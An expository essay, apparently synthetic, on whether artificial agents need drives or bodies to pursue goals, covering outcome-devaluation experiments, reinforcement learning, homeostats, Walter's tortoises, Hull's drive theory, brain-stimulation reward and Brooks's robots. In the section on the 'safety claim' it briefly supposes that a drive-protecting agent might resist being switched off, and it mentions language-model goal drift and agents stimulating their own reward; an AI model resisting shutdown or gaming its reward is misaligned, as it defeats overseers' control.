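# Whether artificial agents need internal drives and a body to pursue goals

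## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Animals pursue goals in bodies they have to keep alive. Hunger, thirst, fatigue and hormones change what an animal seeks, how hard it works and when it stops. Artificial agents, meaning robots and programs that choose actions to bring something about, do not inherit any of this. Researchers in robotics, neuroscience and artificial intelligence disagree about whether such agents need a substitute. Some hold that a machine without needs or a body cannot really pursue anything. Others treat needs and bodies as engineering choices, useful for some jobs and pointless for others.

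Two machines illustrate the disagreement. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, returns to its dock when its battery runs low and, according to iRobot's *i Series Navigation Overview*, resumes an unfinished job after 90 minutes of charging. This is at least faintly like hunger, in that a quantity describing the robot's own condition falls and the robot's behaviour changes. A language-model agent is a program in which a text-generating model repeatedly picks an action, such as editing a file or running a test, and receives the result as new text. It can work for hours on a piece of software. Its working memory may fill up and its budget may run out, but in the usual design it has no quantity of its own to keep near a set level, and finishing the software relieves no need. Yet its goal seems more elaborate than the Roomba's. Whether that impression is right depends on what counts as pursuing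 a goal.

### The devaluation test

In everyday speech, people attribute goals to many things, including thermostats. Experimental psychologists use a narrower notion. Heyes and Dickinson, whose criteria appear in *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, asked for evidence that the agent knows how its actions relate to their outcomes (the belief criterion) and that it in some sense wants those outcomes (the desire criterion). Experimenters test for wanting by changing the outcome's value to the animal and observing whether the action changes too. In this sense, behaviour is goal-directed if it changes when the agent's information about what its actions bring about changes, or when the value of the outcome does.

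Adams and Dickinson reported the effect in 1981, and *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes their experiment. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then paired the pellets with illness, induced by lithium chloride injections, while a comparison group had pellets and illness at separate times. The first group came to eat fewer pellets. When both groups returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, the first group pressed less. Had pellets kept coming, the rats could have learned from eating them that pressing now had a bad result. Without them, a rat had to combine two things it had learned on separate occasions: pressing brings pellets, and pellets are now bad. A rat pressing out of habit, because the lever itself had come to trigger the press,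 would have kept pressing.

Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation, and it does not require poison. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the experimenters gave each mouse 45 minutes to fill up on the flavour of liquid food it had earned by pressing a lever, and on another day did the same with a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned. If an animal does not press less, goal-directed control may have faded or may not yet have formed. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats passed the devaluation test after 16 training sessions and failed it after 31, which is usually explained as a habit setting in, but rats with only two or eight sessions also failed.

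The effect of a need on behavior can also depend on experience. Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press for sucrose in a single session, then immediately made them ill once. In a later test, only the rats that had tasted the sucrose again after the illness pressed less. On the experimenters' account, the illness had left a dormant association, and the rat had to taste the sucrose and find it unpleasant before its new value could affect pressing. They call this incentive learning. In another of their studies, which the forum post *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* retells, rats had to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn that it was especially satisfying in that state. Without that experience, thirst did not make them work harder for it.

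Rescorla got a contrary result. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another, and a single bout of illness after one of the foods reduced the matching action without any re-tasting. The apparatus seems to explain the difference. In the earlier experiments, a rat had to press the lever and then push a panel to get the food. Panel-pushing dropped at once, but lever-pressing dropped only after re-tasting. Rescorla's boxes had no panel, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was the last step before eating. Balleine and colleagues tested this explanation with rats that had to perform two actions in a fixed order for sucrose. Illness reduced the second action, which came just before the sucrose, but not the first. In a follow-up experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action but did not affect the second. This fits the view of Dickinson and Balleine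 (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, that states such as hunger and thirst control goal-directed action by two routes: cues associated with the food directly drive the actions close to it, while actions further away depend on the value the animal has experienced.

Hunger changes how much a rat values food rather than directly driving it to press the lever, and for actions more remote from the food, the change takes effect only through experience. The devaluation test does not require hunger, only an outcome whose value can change and an agent whose actions follow the change, so researchers can try it on software. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) gives two ways to devalue an outcome for a trained language-model agent: set its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless.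 The paper also warns that an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways, so behaviour alone reveals little about how it did so. An agent that stops after being told the outcome is worthless may have taken its lower value into account, or may have treated the statement as an order. How long an agent persists is also ambiguous evidence. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the number of repeated height measurements as one sign of goal-directedness, but acknowledges that a language model can get stuck in a loop of identical outputs, which would look like persistence.

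### Reinforcement learning on a robot with a battery

The standard vocabulary for machines that learn to pursue goals comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the textbook by Sutton and Barto, works through the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office.

The *state* is whatever the agent has to go on when it decides, here just the battery charge, high or low. The *actions* are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, to go and recharge. The *reward* is +1 for each can and −3 if the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot. A *policy* assigns each action a probability in each state. What the agent tries to maximise is not the next reward but the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting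 for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return when the agent starts in that state and follows that policy.

In an example with invented numbers, a search brings two cans on average and a wait brings 0.3. Searching on a high charge leaves it high 80% of the time. Searching on a low charge drains the battery 30% of the time, in which case the robot collects nothing, receives the penalty of 3 and starts again on a high charge. One more search on a low charge therefore earns 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 on average, while recharging earns 0. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the robot keeps searching. With γ = 0.9, later rewards also count, and the robot does better to recharge. If it searches on a high charge and recharges on a low one, a high charge is worth about 16.9 and a low charge about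 15.3, whereas searching once more on the low charge before returning to that policy is worth about 14.7.

The robot recharges even though it gets no reward for having a full battery. The charge level matters only because it affects how many cans the robot collects and how often it has to be rescued. A machine can therefore look after itself because it has an outside task and some foresight, so keeping its battery charged does not show that it has a need in any richer sense.

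The devaluation test can distinguish two versions of the same robot. Suppose that cans become worthless after training. A robot that has stored only which action worked best in each state will keep collecting them until new experience lowers the old values. A robot that has stored what each action leads to, and chooses on that basis, can use the cans' new value and change course at once. The two robots have the same battery but differ in how they use information. A vacuum cleaner with the rule "low charge, go to dock" would presumably keep docking at a charger that supplied no current, so it would fail the test on that action, although it resembles a hungry animal.

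Arguments about bodies tend to get confused over the formalism's boundary between agent and environment, which does not follow the body's surface. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* assigns to the environment anything the agent cannot change at will, including a robot's motors and sensors or an animal's muscles. Reward also counts as external, even when a device inside the body computes it. A reward that is "internal" in the biological sense is therefore "external" in the textbook sense, and two authors who disagree about whether rewards come from inside may only be drawing the boundary in different places.

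### Goal, reward and drive

Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. The hypothesis has worked well for setting up learning problems, but it also makes it easy to confuse three things that can be separate in a finished agent.

A *represented goal* is information inside an agent about an outcome to bring about, which the agent uses to choose what to do. A user can give an agent such a goal in a sentence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks for represented goals by training probes, small programs that try to read goal-relevant information from the agent's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but testing whether the agent acts on it requires a further experiment in which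 someone alters the information and observes the agent's behaviour.

A *training reward* is the number used to shape an agent's policy during training. The policy can work without it afterward. If we switch off learning in the can-collecting robot and delete the code that counts cans, the robot still collects them. Saying that such an agent "wants reward" describes how it was trained, which may or may not be what guides it now.

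A *drive* is a number that grows as an agent's internal state variables, such as charge or temperature, move away from their set points, the values that the agent has to keep. Keeping them there is called homeostasis. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) defines reward as the fall in a drive. If the set point for charge is 80% and the drive is simply the distance from it, charging from 30% to 60% gives a reward of 30, while charging from 80% to 90% gives a reward of −10. The reward for charging therefore depends on the robot's current charge. In a design like this, the drive determines the reward during training, and the internal variables still affect behaviour afterwards because the policy takes them as input. Either role can exist without the other. A chess program can have a training reward and no drive, and a Roomba's docking rule responds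 to an internal variable without any reward.

### Two kinds of embodiment

"Having a body" is similarly ambiguous. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) separates external embodiment, which concerns interaction with the outside world, from internal embodiment, which it defines as the persistent modelling of an agent's own internal state. A robot arm on a production line may have plenty of external embodiment but almost no internal embodiment. A program with no limbs could in principle have internal embodiment, since the internal variables it models need not copy biology. UCLA Health's summary of the work for general readers, *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body.’*, lists uncertainty, processing load and confidence as candidate variables.

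Modelling one's own state is a weak requirement, however, if nothing depends on the model. A Roomba on its dock pulses red when its charge is too low to start cleaning, according to iRobot's *Overview of the Roomba® i Series battery and charging*, but covering the light with tape does not change how the robot behaves. Feeding the controller a false low charge reading, however, should send even a fully charged robot back to its dock. This kind of interference tests whether an internal variable regulates behaviour. Internal embodiment is worth arguing about only in the stronger sense, where persistent internal variables regulate what the agent does. UCLA Health describes the proposal in this sense, with signals that shape the system's outputs and constrain its behaviour over time.

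Kadambi and colleagues suggest testing for internal embodiment by putting a model in an environment where variables such as energy and temperature fluctuate, and seeing whether it rests or looks for food even when this conflicts with its task. A robot vacuum cleaner that stops halfway through a room to recharge already passes a crude version of this test. Internal embodiment in the minimal sense is therefore easy to build, and any large benefits its advocates expect must come from more than a regulated variable.

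### Four things that "needed" can mean

People who say that artificial agents need drives or a body may be making any of four claims, and evidence against one often doesn't count against the others.

The *behaviour claim* is that there is no goal-directed behaviour without internal drives or a body. It is the strongest of the four claims and the easiest to refute, because one counterexample would be enough. This would be an agent with neither drives nor a body that changes its actions appropriately when an outcome loses its value and when the link between action and outcome changes. The situations would have to be varied enough to rule out a memorised response. The claim can be protected by defining goal-directed behaviour so that such an agent doesn't count. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* describes goal-directed action as directed at states of the external world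 and "motivated by states of the internal environment". If "internal environment" means the condition of a living body, no program could qualify, and no experiment could decide whether the claim is true.

According to the *ownership claim*, an agent without drives or a body may behave as if it had goals, but the goals belong to its designer or user. Its defenders can cite Yoshida and colleagues' point that in standard reinforcement learning the designer fixes the rewards in advance. But somebody also has to choose the set points of an artificial drive, and evolution set the rat's, so a goal's origin cannot be what makes it the agent's own. Departing from instructions does not seem to be enough either. In *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, language-model agents managed share portfolios under goals such as profit or low emissions. After a switch of goals, the agents whose stated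 aim had drifted nearly always stated a blend of the old and new goals. Few people would call that blend the agent's own just because nobody had asked for it. The claim needs an independent criterion for ownership before any observation can count for or against it. For example, if an agent owns a goal when it maintains that goal as circumstances change and gives up other things for it, then an agent without drives that did this would count against the claim, and so would an agent with drives that did not.

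The *competence claim* is a matter of degree: without drives or a body, an agent pursues goals less flexibly, less persistently or with poorer information. A test would give the same tasks to two agents that differ only in the internal variables or the body. The failure of a single bodiless system is not enough to establish the claim, because it may come from thin training data or a small model. If the two agents perform equally well, the claim fails. It is also much less interesting if the bodiless agent catches up as soon as it receives the same information another way, such as through a line of text giving the battery level.

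The *safety claim* is that goal pursuit without drives or a body is harder to keep within bounds. Marco Iacoboni, a senior author of the embodiment paper, makes this claim together with the competence claim. He told UCLA Health that the missing internal state limits safety as well as performance, because a system without internal costs has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors or resist manipulation. It would count against the claim if agents without drives stayed within their limits as reliably as agents with them, and it would count more heavily if drives made agents less reliable. For example, an agent that protects its energy supply even at the expense of its task, as the proposed homeostatic test demands, may also have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

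## 1943 to 1954: self-regulating machines, and rats that stimulated their own brains

A seven-page essay from 1943 defined purpose in a way that required neither needs nor a living body. It grew out of the wartime work of the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, calls the project unsuccessful but says it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between how things are and how they should be. The third author, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, had been the chief collaborator of Walter Cannon, who had made homeostasis a central idea in physiology. According to *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early account of the field, organisms and machines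 posed the same problem of signals in closed paths, in which information mattered rather than energy.

### Purpose as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies behaviour from the outside, regardless of what the behaving object is made of. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. It is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a final state in which the object has a definite relation in space or time to something else. By this definition, a target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully but a clock does not, because the clock's movement tends toward no particular final state, even though somebody designed it for a purpose.

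The mechanism is negative feedback, in which the object's distance from its goal, the error, controls what it does next so that the error shrinks. A machine homing on a moving light turns right when the light is to its right, and turns less as it comes into line. If it corrects too strongly, it overshoots, faces a larger error on the other side, overshoots further and finally misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, fail in the same way. Such a patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this feedback. Comparing machines with organisms had therefore at least produced a hypothesis that physiologists could investigate.

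The essay also ranks purposeful behaviour by how far it looks ahead. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires two predictions, one for the target and one for the stone. A frog strikes at a fly too quickly for any signal to correct the movement, so the essay classes the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback. But it also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Perhaps the authors meant that the frog needs a signal from the fly to start the strike, though not to steer it.

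This definition doesn't mention needs. If it is correct, the torpedo was already a counterexample to the behaviour claim in 1943. However, the torpedo would fail the devaluation test. Its error signal carries the target's direction but not whether the target is still worth hitting, so it would keep chasing a ship that had surrendered. It would also fail if the link between action and outcome changed. With its rudder wired backwards, it would keep steering away from the ship.

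The philosopher Richard Taylor argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the definition was far too broad. It counts any change of an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a static object behaves whenever other things move around it. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January would have a purpose, because it has reached a definite relation in time to another event. Taylor did not think that requiring feedback solved the problem, since a ship could tow a torpedo by a rope tied to the torpedo's nose, and the rope would correct every deviation until the torpedo hit the hull. The definition also excludes some purposeful behaviour. Ralph Barton Perry, an earlier philosopher, had described someone hunting for a pin where there is none, who has a purpose even though there is no pin to send the signals.

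In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's many objections to their earlier paper. They asked what important difference there would be between a car that a driver steers at a man to run him down and a car that does the same with mechanical sense organs and controls. They insisted that purpose must be recognisable from the act, not from speculation about what is inside. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a living driver, but it does not deal with the torpedo on a rope. An observer who only watches may see the same path whether the torpedo steers or the ship tows it. To tell which, somebody has to interfere, for instance by cutting the rope. In a rejoinder, Taylor proposed that a purpose involves a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, neither of which has to be conscious. His analysis is close to the two criteria behind the devaluation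 test, in which experimenters later interfered with rats' behaviour instead of only watching it.

### The homeostat

In the late 1940s, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could cope with the backwards rudder. Di Paolo (2006) describes it as an electromagnetic device of four units that an experimenter could couple in different ways. Each unit carried a pivoted magnet that could swing to either side of centre. The unit sent a current, determined by the magnet's displacement, to the other three units and back to itself, so the four magnets continually moved one another. A setting on each incoming current fixed its strength and direction. Ashby controlled some settings by hand and left others to uniselectors, which were stepping switches from telephone equipment. Each uniselector had 25 positions, whose electrical values he had chosen at random.

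Ashby used the term *essential variables* for quantities that an organism has to keep within limits to survive, such as body temperature. In the homeostat, the essential variables were the magnets' displacements. A unit's uniselector moved only when its magnet went outside its limits. It then stepped to the next position, which changed the unit's wiring. If the magnet was still outside its limits a few seconds later, the uniselector stepped again. Four uniselectors with 25 positions each gave the machine 25⁴ = 390,625 possible combinations.

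A simplified unit with invented numbers shows the effect. Let x be the magnet's displacement in degrees, and let w be a number that represents the wiring. At each step, the returning currents change x by w times its present value. This multiplies x by 1 + w, so the magnet settles if w is between −2 and 0.

With w = −0.5, a knock that displaces the magnet by 8 degrees dies away, and the displacement falls to 4, 2 and then 1. If the experimenter reverses a connection, w becomes +0.5 and the same knock grows from 8 degrees to 12, 18, 27, 41 and 61. If the limit is 45 degrees, the uniselector steps, and it happens to land on w = −2.1. The push is now in the right direction but too strong, so the magnet swings from 61 to −67, past the limit on the other side. The uniselector steps again and lands on −0.6. The displacement shrinks to −27, −11 and −4, and the uniselector stays where it is. The machine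 has no way of testing whether −0.6 is a good setting. The search stops only because the magnet is back within the limit, and a value of −0.5 would have worked as well.

Ashby demonstrated this on the real machine with three units in a loop. Unit 1 acted on unit 2 through a uniselector, unit 2 acted on unit 3 through a hand control, and unit 3 acted back on unit 1. When he reversed the hand control, the magnets were unstable until the uniselector reversed the link from unit 1 to unit 2, which cancelled his change. In another demonstration, he trained the machine to move magnet 2 the opposite way when he pushed magnet 1. Whenever it failed, he punished it by forcing magnet 3 to an extreme position. It gave the wrong response twice, then the right one on the next three tests.

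An ordinary stable machine, such as a thermostat, returns to its set point after a disturbance as long as its wiring suits the situation. Ashby called his machine ultrastable because it could also replace wiring that no longer suited the situation. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* defines it as a machine that comes to rest only when it has found a behaviour that keeps the critical variable within limits. Di Paolo distinguishes disturbances that the existing wiring can correct from those that require new wiring. He says that a system that reorganises itself after the second kind can be said to have learned, although whether this counts as learning depends on the timescale.

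Ashby compared the homeostat with *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives attached in a tube. When an experimenter let a stream of carmine grains fall on it, the animal first bent aside, then reversed the current of water around its mouth, then shrank into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. It tried one thing after another until the irritation stopped. Ashby held that any creature that adapts by trial and error in this way must work on the same principle as the homeostat. But trial and error is slow. If a hundred units each had an even chance of settling at every step, and all of them had to settle together, they would need an average of 2¹⁰⁰ tries, or about 4 × 10²² years at one try a second. Ashby therefore supposed that organisms consist of loosely connected parts that can settle separately.

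The machine also had no memory of earlier solutions. If the experimenter reversed a connection and later restored it, the machine had to search again from wherever its switches stood. It had homeostasis without allostasis, since it changed its switches only after a limit was crossed and could not act ahead of trouble. For animals, Ashby placed the trigger short of the lethal limit so that the search could begin in time. The homeostat shows that an internal variable with limits can be enough to make a machine find new behaviour, which supports a modest version of the competence claim. It gives less support to the ownership claim, because a magnet at the end of its range did the homeostat no harm, and its displacement was "essential" only because Ashby had decided to treat it so.

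### Tortoises that went home to recharge

In the tortoises built by William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, the internal variable at least had consequences for the machine. Walter built the first two, Elmer and Elsie, in 1948 and 1949 and described them in *The Living Brain* (1953). Each was a three-wheeled vehicle under a shell, with one motor to drive the front wheel and another to steer it. A photocell turned with the steering column, so it always faced the same way as the front wheel, and a contact closed when something pushed against the shell. Two valves, the glass amplifiers that preceded transistors, linked these two sensors to the motors.

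In the dark, the steering motor kept turning, so the photocell swept the room and the tortoise wandered in loops. When the photocell detected a moderate light, the steering stopped and the tortoise drove toward the light. A very bright light started the steering again, and the tortoise veered off. When the shell struck something, the contact turned the amplifier into an oscillator. The tortoise then alternately pushed and turned, and did not respond to light until it was free.

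According to Walter, the tortoise's amplifier became less sensitive as its battery ran down, so a given lamp had less effect on the motors. This let the battery level change the tortoise's behavior without a separate hunger sensor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tortoise approaches a lamp when brightness times sensitivity is between 2 and 10, and turns away above 10. A lamp of brightness 12 marks the charging hutch. With a full battery and a sensitivity of 1, the product is 12 and the lamp repels the tortoise. With a low battery and a sensitivity of 0.7, the product is 8.4 and the same lamp attracts it. Inside the hutch, the tortoise touched the charging contacts and its motors stopped. Once the battery was full, the lamp repelled the tortoise again and it left.

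The design is simple, with one falling voltage reversing the tortoise's response to a stimulus. It also meets the stronger standard for internal embodiment, because the internal variable regulates behaviour. But the tortoise had no information about what would follow from reaching the lamp. It would have gone just as readily to an equally bright lamp with no charger, and its battery would have run flat there.

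In the 1990s, Owen Holland and colleagues at the University of the West of England built working replicas of Walter's tortoises, which explored, approached lights and got round obstacles much as he had described. The evidence for the recharging cycle is weaker and comes largely from Walter's own account, which a 1950 BBC newsreel repeated. His long-exposure photographs trace the tortoises' paths but not their battery voltage, so they cannot show how reliably low charge, rather than chance, brought a tortoise home. Walter also reported that a tortoise with a small lamp on its head danced in front of a mirror, and said that in an animal people might take this as a sign of self-awareness. The wiring explains the dance more simply. The head lamp went out whenever the photocell locked on to a light, so the reflection vanished as soon as the tortoise found it. The steering and the lamp then came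 on again, and the cycle repeated.

### Hull's theory of drives

While Wiener's group was removing needs from the definition of purpose, the American psychologist Clark Hull was making them the basis of all learning. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), he proposed that an animal learns an action when the action leads to a reduction in a need, such as hunger. Each such event strengthens the connection between the situation and the action. Reinforcement-learning researchers later revived the idea that reward is the fall in a drive and gave it a new formula. Hull's best-known formula concerns performance:

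E = H × D

Here H is habit strength, D is the current drive, and E is the resulting tendency to act. Habit strength grows toward a ceiling with each rewarded repetition. With H = 0.6, a drive of 10 gives a tendency of 6, while a drive of 2 gives 1.2. With no drive, even a perfect habit produces no tendency to act, which amounts to the behaviour claim, at least for animals.

Two of Hull's associates, Stanley Williams and Theodore Perin, gave groups of rats between 5 and 90 rewarded lever presses and then switched off the food. The rats pressed more times before giving up if they had had more training, and also if they had gone about 22 hours without food instead of 3. Training had a larger effect in the hungrier rats, which fitted Hull's idea that training and hunger multiply.

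Other animals worked for things that met no need. Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby reported in 1950 that hungry rats learned to choose the arm of a maze that led to saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. The attraction persisted even though the sweet taste kept arriving without food. It should have faded if the rats had simply learned earlier in life to associate sweetness with nourishment, as a defender of Hull could argue. In the same year, Harry Harlow and colleagues described monkeys that repeatedly took mechanical puzzles apart without a food reward.

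The timing of drinking was also a problem for Hull's theory. When experimenters gave water to thirsty dogs whose gullets opened to the outside, so that nothing they swallowed reached the stomach, the dogs drank roughly the amount they lacked and then stopped. Something in the mouth or throat had ended the drinking before the body's need had changed. However, Neal Miller and Marion Kessen found in 1952 that hungry rats would learn a maze for milk delivered straight into the stomach, although they learned faster if they could drink it. Animals could therefore learn from relief of a need without taste, as well as from taste without relief, which made the relief Hull had proposed one source of reward among several.

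Outcome devaluation exposed a different gap in the formula. In Adams and Dickinson's experiment, both groups of rats were hungry and had practised pressing the lever equally, so H and D were the same for both and the formula predicts equal pressing. But one group had learned, away from the lever, that the pellets were now bad, and the formula has no term for that knowledge.

### Reward without relief

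In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University separated reward from need much more sharply. Olds had noticed that a rat kept returning to the part of a table where he had passed a weak current through an electrode in its brain. They then implanted electrodes in 15 rats and put each rat in a box with a lever that switched on the current. They reported the results in *Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation of Septal Area and Other Regions of Rat Brain*.

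How much a rat pressed the lever depended on where its electrode was. Olds and Milner scored the share of time each rat spent responding, and counted a pause of 30 seconds or more as not responding. The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region near the middle of the forebrain, responded 75 to 92% of the time while the current was available, and 6 to 21% after the experimenters disconnected it. One averaged 742 presses an hour and made over 7,500 in 12 hours. Another rat, with its electrode in a tract running to the thalamus, reached 1,920 an hour, or about one every two seconds. Two rats with electrodes in the cingulate cortex responded a little over a third of the time. Rats with electrodes in some of the sensory pathways stopped pressing while the lever delivered current.

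Fifteen rats were a small sample for mapping so many brain sites, but the septal result was too large to dismiss. Normally, an animal mostly has to find something useful, such as food, water or warmth, before the brain processes that reinforce an action become active. The electrode activated those processes directly without providing any of these, and the rat learned to press the lever as it would have for food. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy showed that this could be harmful. They gave hungry rats one hour a day to choose between a lever for food and a lever for brain stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they began to starve. The experimenters had installed both the wire and the lever, so the rats had not found a way to stimulate their reward systems by themselves. Whether artificial agents could do so became a serious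 question much later.

Hull's supporters could still argue that the current might reduce the drive itself, by quieting whatever brain activity constitutes hunger. Experiments in the early 1960s made this unlikely. At many sites in the hypothalamus, stimulation that a rat would work to receive also made it start eating when it was well fed. A current that relieved hunger should not have had this effect. The stimulation seemed to reward the rat and make it want food at the same time.

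### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, gave reasons to doubt the view, common for decades, that these experiments had discovered pleasure centres. He measured pleasure separately from how hard a rat will work for something. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do, and an experimenter can count these reactions while putting liquid directly into the rat's mouth. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the hypothalamus of rats at sites where the current made them eat. If the rats ate more because food had become more pleasant, they should have licked their lips more during stimulation. They did not, and if anything they showed more signs of dislike.

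Experiments with dopamine, a chemical messenger that many researchers had identified with pleasure, had similar results. Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed almost all of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats no longer sought food and would have starved without tube feeding, yet they reacted to sugar as positively as before. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels ran to a sweet reward more eagerly than normal mice but showed no more pleasure in tasting it. Berridge and Robinson therefore distinguish "liking", the pleasure of getting something, from "wanting", the pull of a reward or a cue for it.

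On this reading, a rat pressing a lever 742 times an hour may be driven by a want that the current keeps renewing, without being satisfied or even pleased. The taste experiments cannot prove this, because they measure how much a rat enjoys sugar, not how the current feels. But they do show that working hard for something is not proof of enjoying it, and that not all motivation is desire for an expected good. "Wanting" in Berridge's sense can attach to a cue without any calculation of what the cue will bring, so thousands of lever presses are not by themselves evidence of goal-directed behaviour.

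Needs still matter in this account. Berridge and another colleague, Mike Robinson, showed in 2013 that a bodily state can change "wanting" before the animal has had a chance to learn the reward's new value. Their rats learned to expect a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea when a particular lever appeared, and they shrank from the lever. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that made them severely short of salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted salt in their new condition. Balleine and Dickinson's thirsty rats, by contrast, had to drink the sugar water before thirst made them work harder for it. This difference would fit Dickinson and Balleine's two routes, since the salt-deprived rats were drawn to a cue, whereas the thirsty ones had to press a lever to obtain an outcome. A single number for drive,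 such as Hull's D, cannot account for both effects.

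## 1986 to 2009: behaviour from the body, and the claim that goals need a living one

Many mobile robots of the 1970s and early 1980s worked from a description of their surroundings. The best known was Shakey, which engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built around 1970. It turned camera images into statements about a room, searched for a sequence of actions that would achieve a stated goal, and carried out the sequence. A mistake in the description could spoil everything that followed, and the room could change while the robot was computing. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought that robots could do without such a description, as insects seem to. The machine in his *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986) has more in common with Walter's tortoises than with Shakey.

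### Wandering and seeking without a plan

Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers of control. Each layer linked sensors to motors by its own route, and Brooks could add a layer without rebuilding the ones beneath it.

The lowest layer kept Allen from hitting things. Sonar measured the distance to surrounding objects, and each echo acted as a push away from the object that returned it, weakening with the square of the distance. Allen sat still when left alone in the middle of a room and moved away when somebody walked up to it. A separate reflex halted it if something was directly in front. The second layer made Allen wander by choosing a random heading about every ten seconds and adding it to the pushes. The third layer used the sonar to find open space in the distance and replaced the random heading with one toward that space.

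Suppose, with invented numbers, that the second layer sets a heading of north with a strength of 1 and that a chair stands to the north-east. From two metres away, the chair's push has a strength of 0.25, and the sum of the two sends Allen about 12 degrees west of north. From one metre away, the push has a strength of 1 and Allen heads 68 degrees west of north. Allen gets past the chair without identifying it or planning a detour. Because obstacles deflected it in this way, Allen rarely went exactly where the third layer was steering it, so that layer measured from the wheels how far the robot had travelled and corrected the heading.

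To an observer, Allen seems to pick a destination and find a way to it. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that the central goal exists only in the observer's description, because the robot is a collection of competing behaviours. He seems right that Allen had no central goal, but its third layer kept track of where it was heading, so the robot had at least a little information about an outcome and used it to steer.

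Herbert, which Brooks's student Jonathan Connell built in the late 1980s, comes closer to having no such information. It collected empty drink cans from offices, and it inspired the can-collecting robot in Sutton and Barto's textbook. One group of behaviours drove Herbert until it stood in front of a can. These behaviours sent no message to the arm. The arm's own behaviours monitored the wheels, and the arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, and the arm drew back when the hand closed. Each action left the world in a condition that triggered the next. If a person put a can into the hand, Herbert drew back its arm as if it had found the can itself.

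Herbert would fail the devaluation test, because its circuits could not register that cans had become worthless, and it would go on collecting them. Brooks had shown that useful, apparently purposeful behaviour needs much less internal machinery than engineers had assumed, but he had not shown the same for goal-directed behaviour in the strict sense.

In *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh accepted that a surprising amount of competent action can run without concepts, as long as the relevant properties can be sensed. But he argued that people often act on what is absent. They take precautions against things that have not happened, predict what someone else will do, follow advice, and work out how much paper a parcel needs before they cut it. The present scene cannot supply everything these actions depend on. Adams and Dickinson's rats, which pressed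 the lever less although there was no pellet in the box, are a modest example of acting on what is absent.

Another of Brooks's students, Maja Matarić, had by then built Toto, a robot that could head for places beyond the range of its sensors without a central map. As Toto followed walls and corridors, it created a small process for each landmark it met and linked it to the processes for neighbouring landmarks. When a person selected a landmark, its process sent a signal through these links, and Toto set off toward the neighbour on the shortest route by which the signal had reached it. Toto is evidence for layered control, but it also supports Kirsh's main point, since the robot had to store information about places it could not sense.

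### Bodies that do part of the controlling

Allen still needed circuits to turn sonar echoes into movement. In some machines, the body's shape and weight produce movement that would otherwise require a controller. The clearest example is the passive-dynamic walker, a set of jointed legs that walks down a gentle slope without motors, sensors or a computer. Toymakers have built these walkers since at least 1888. In the late 1980s, Tad McGeer, an aeronautical engineer, developed a version with knees that looked strikingly human from the side.

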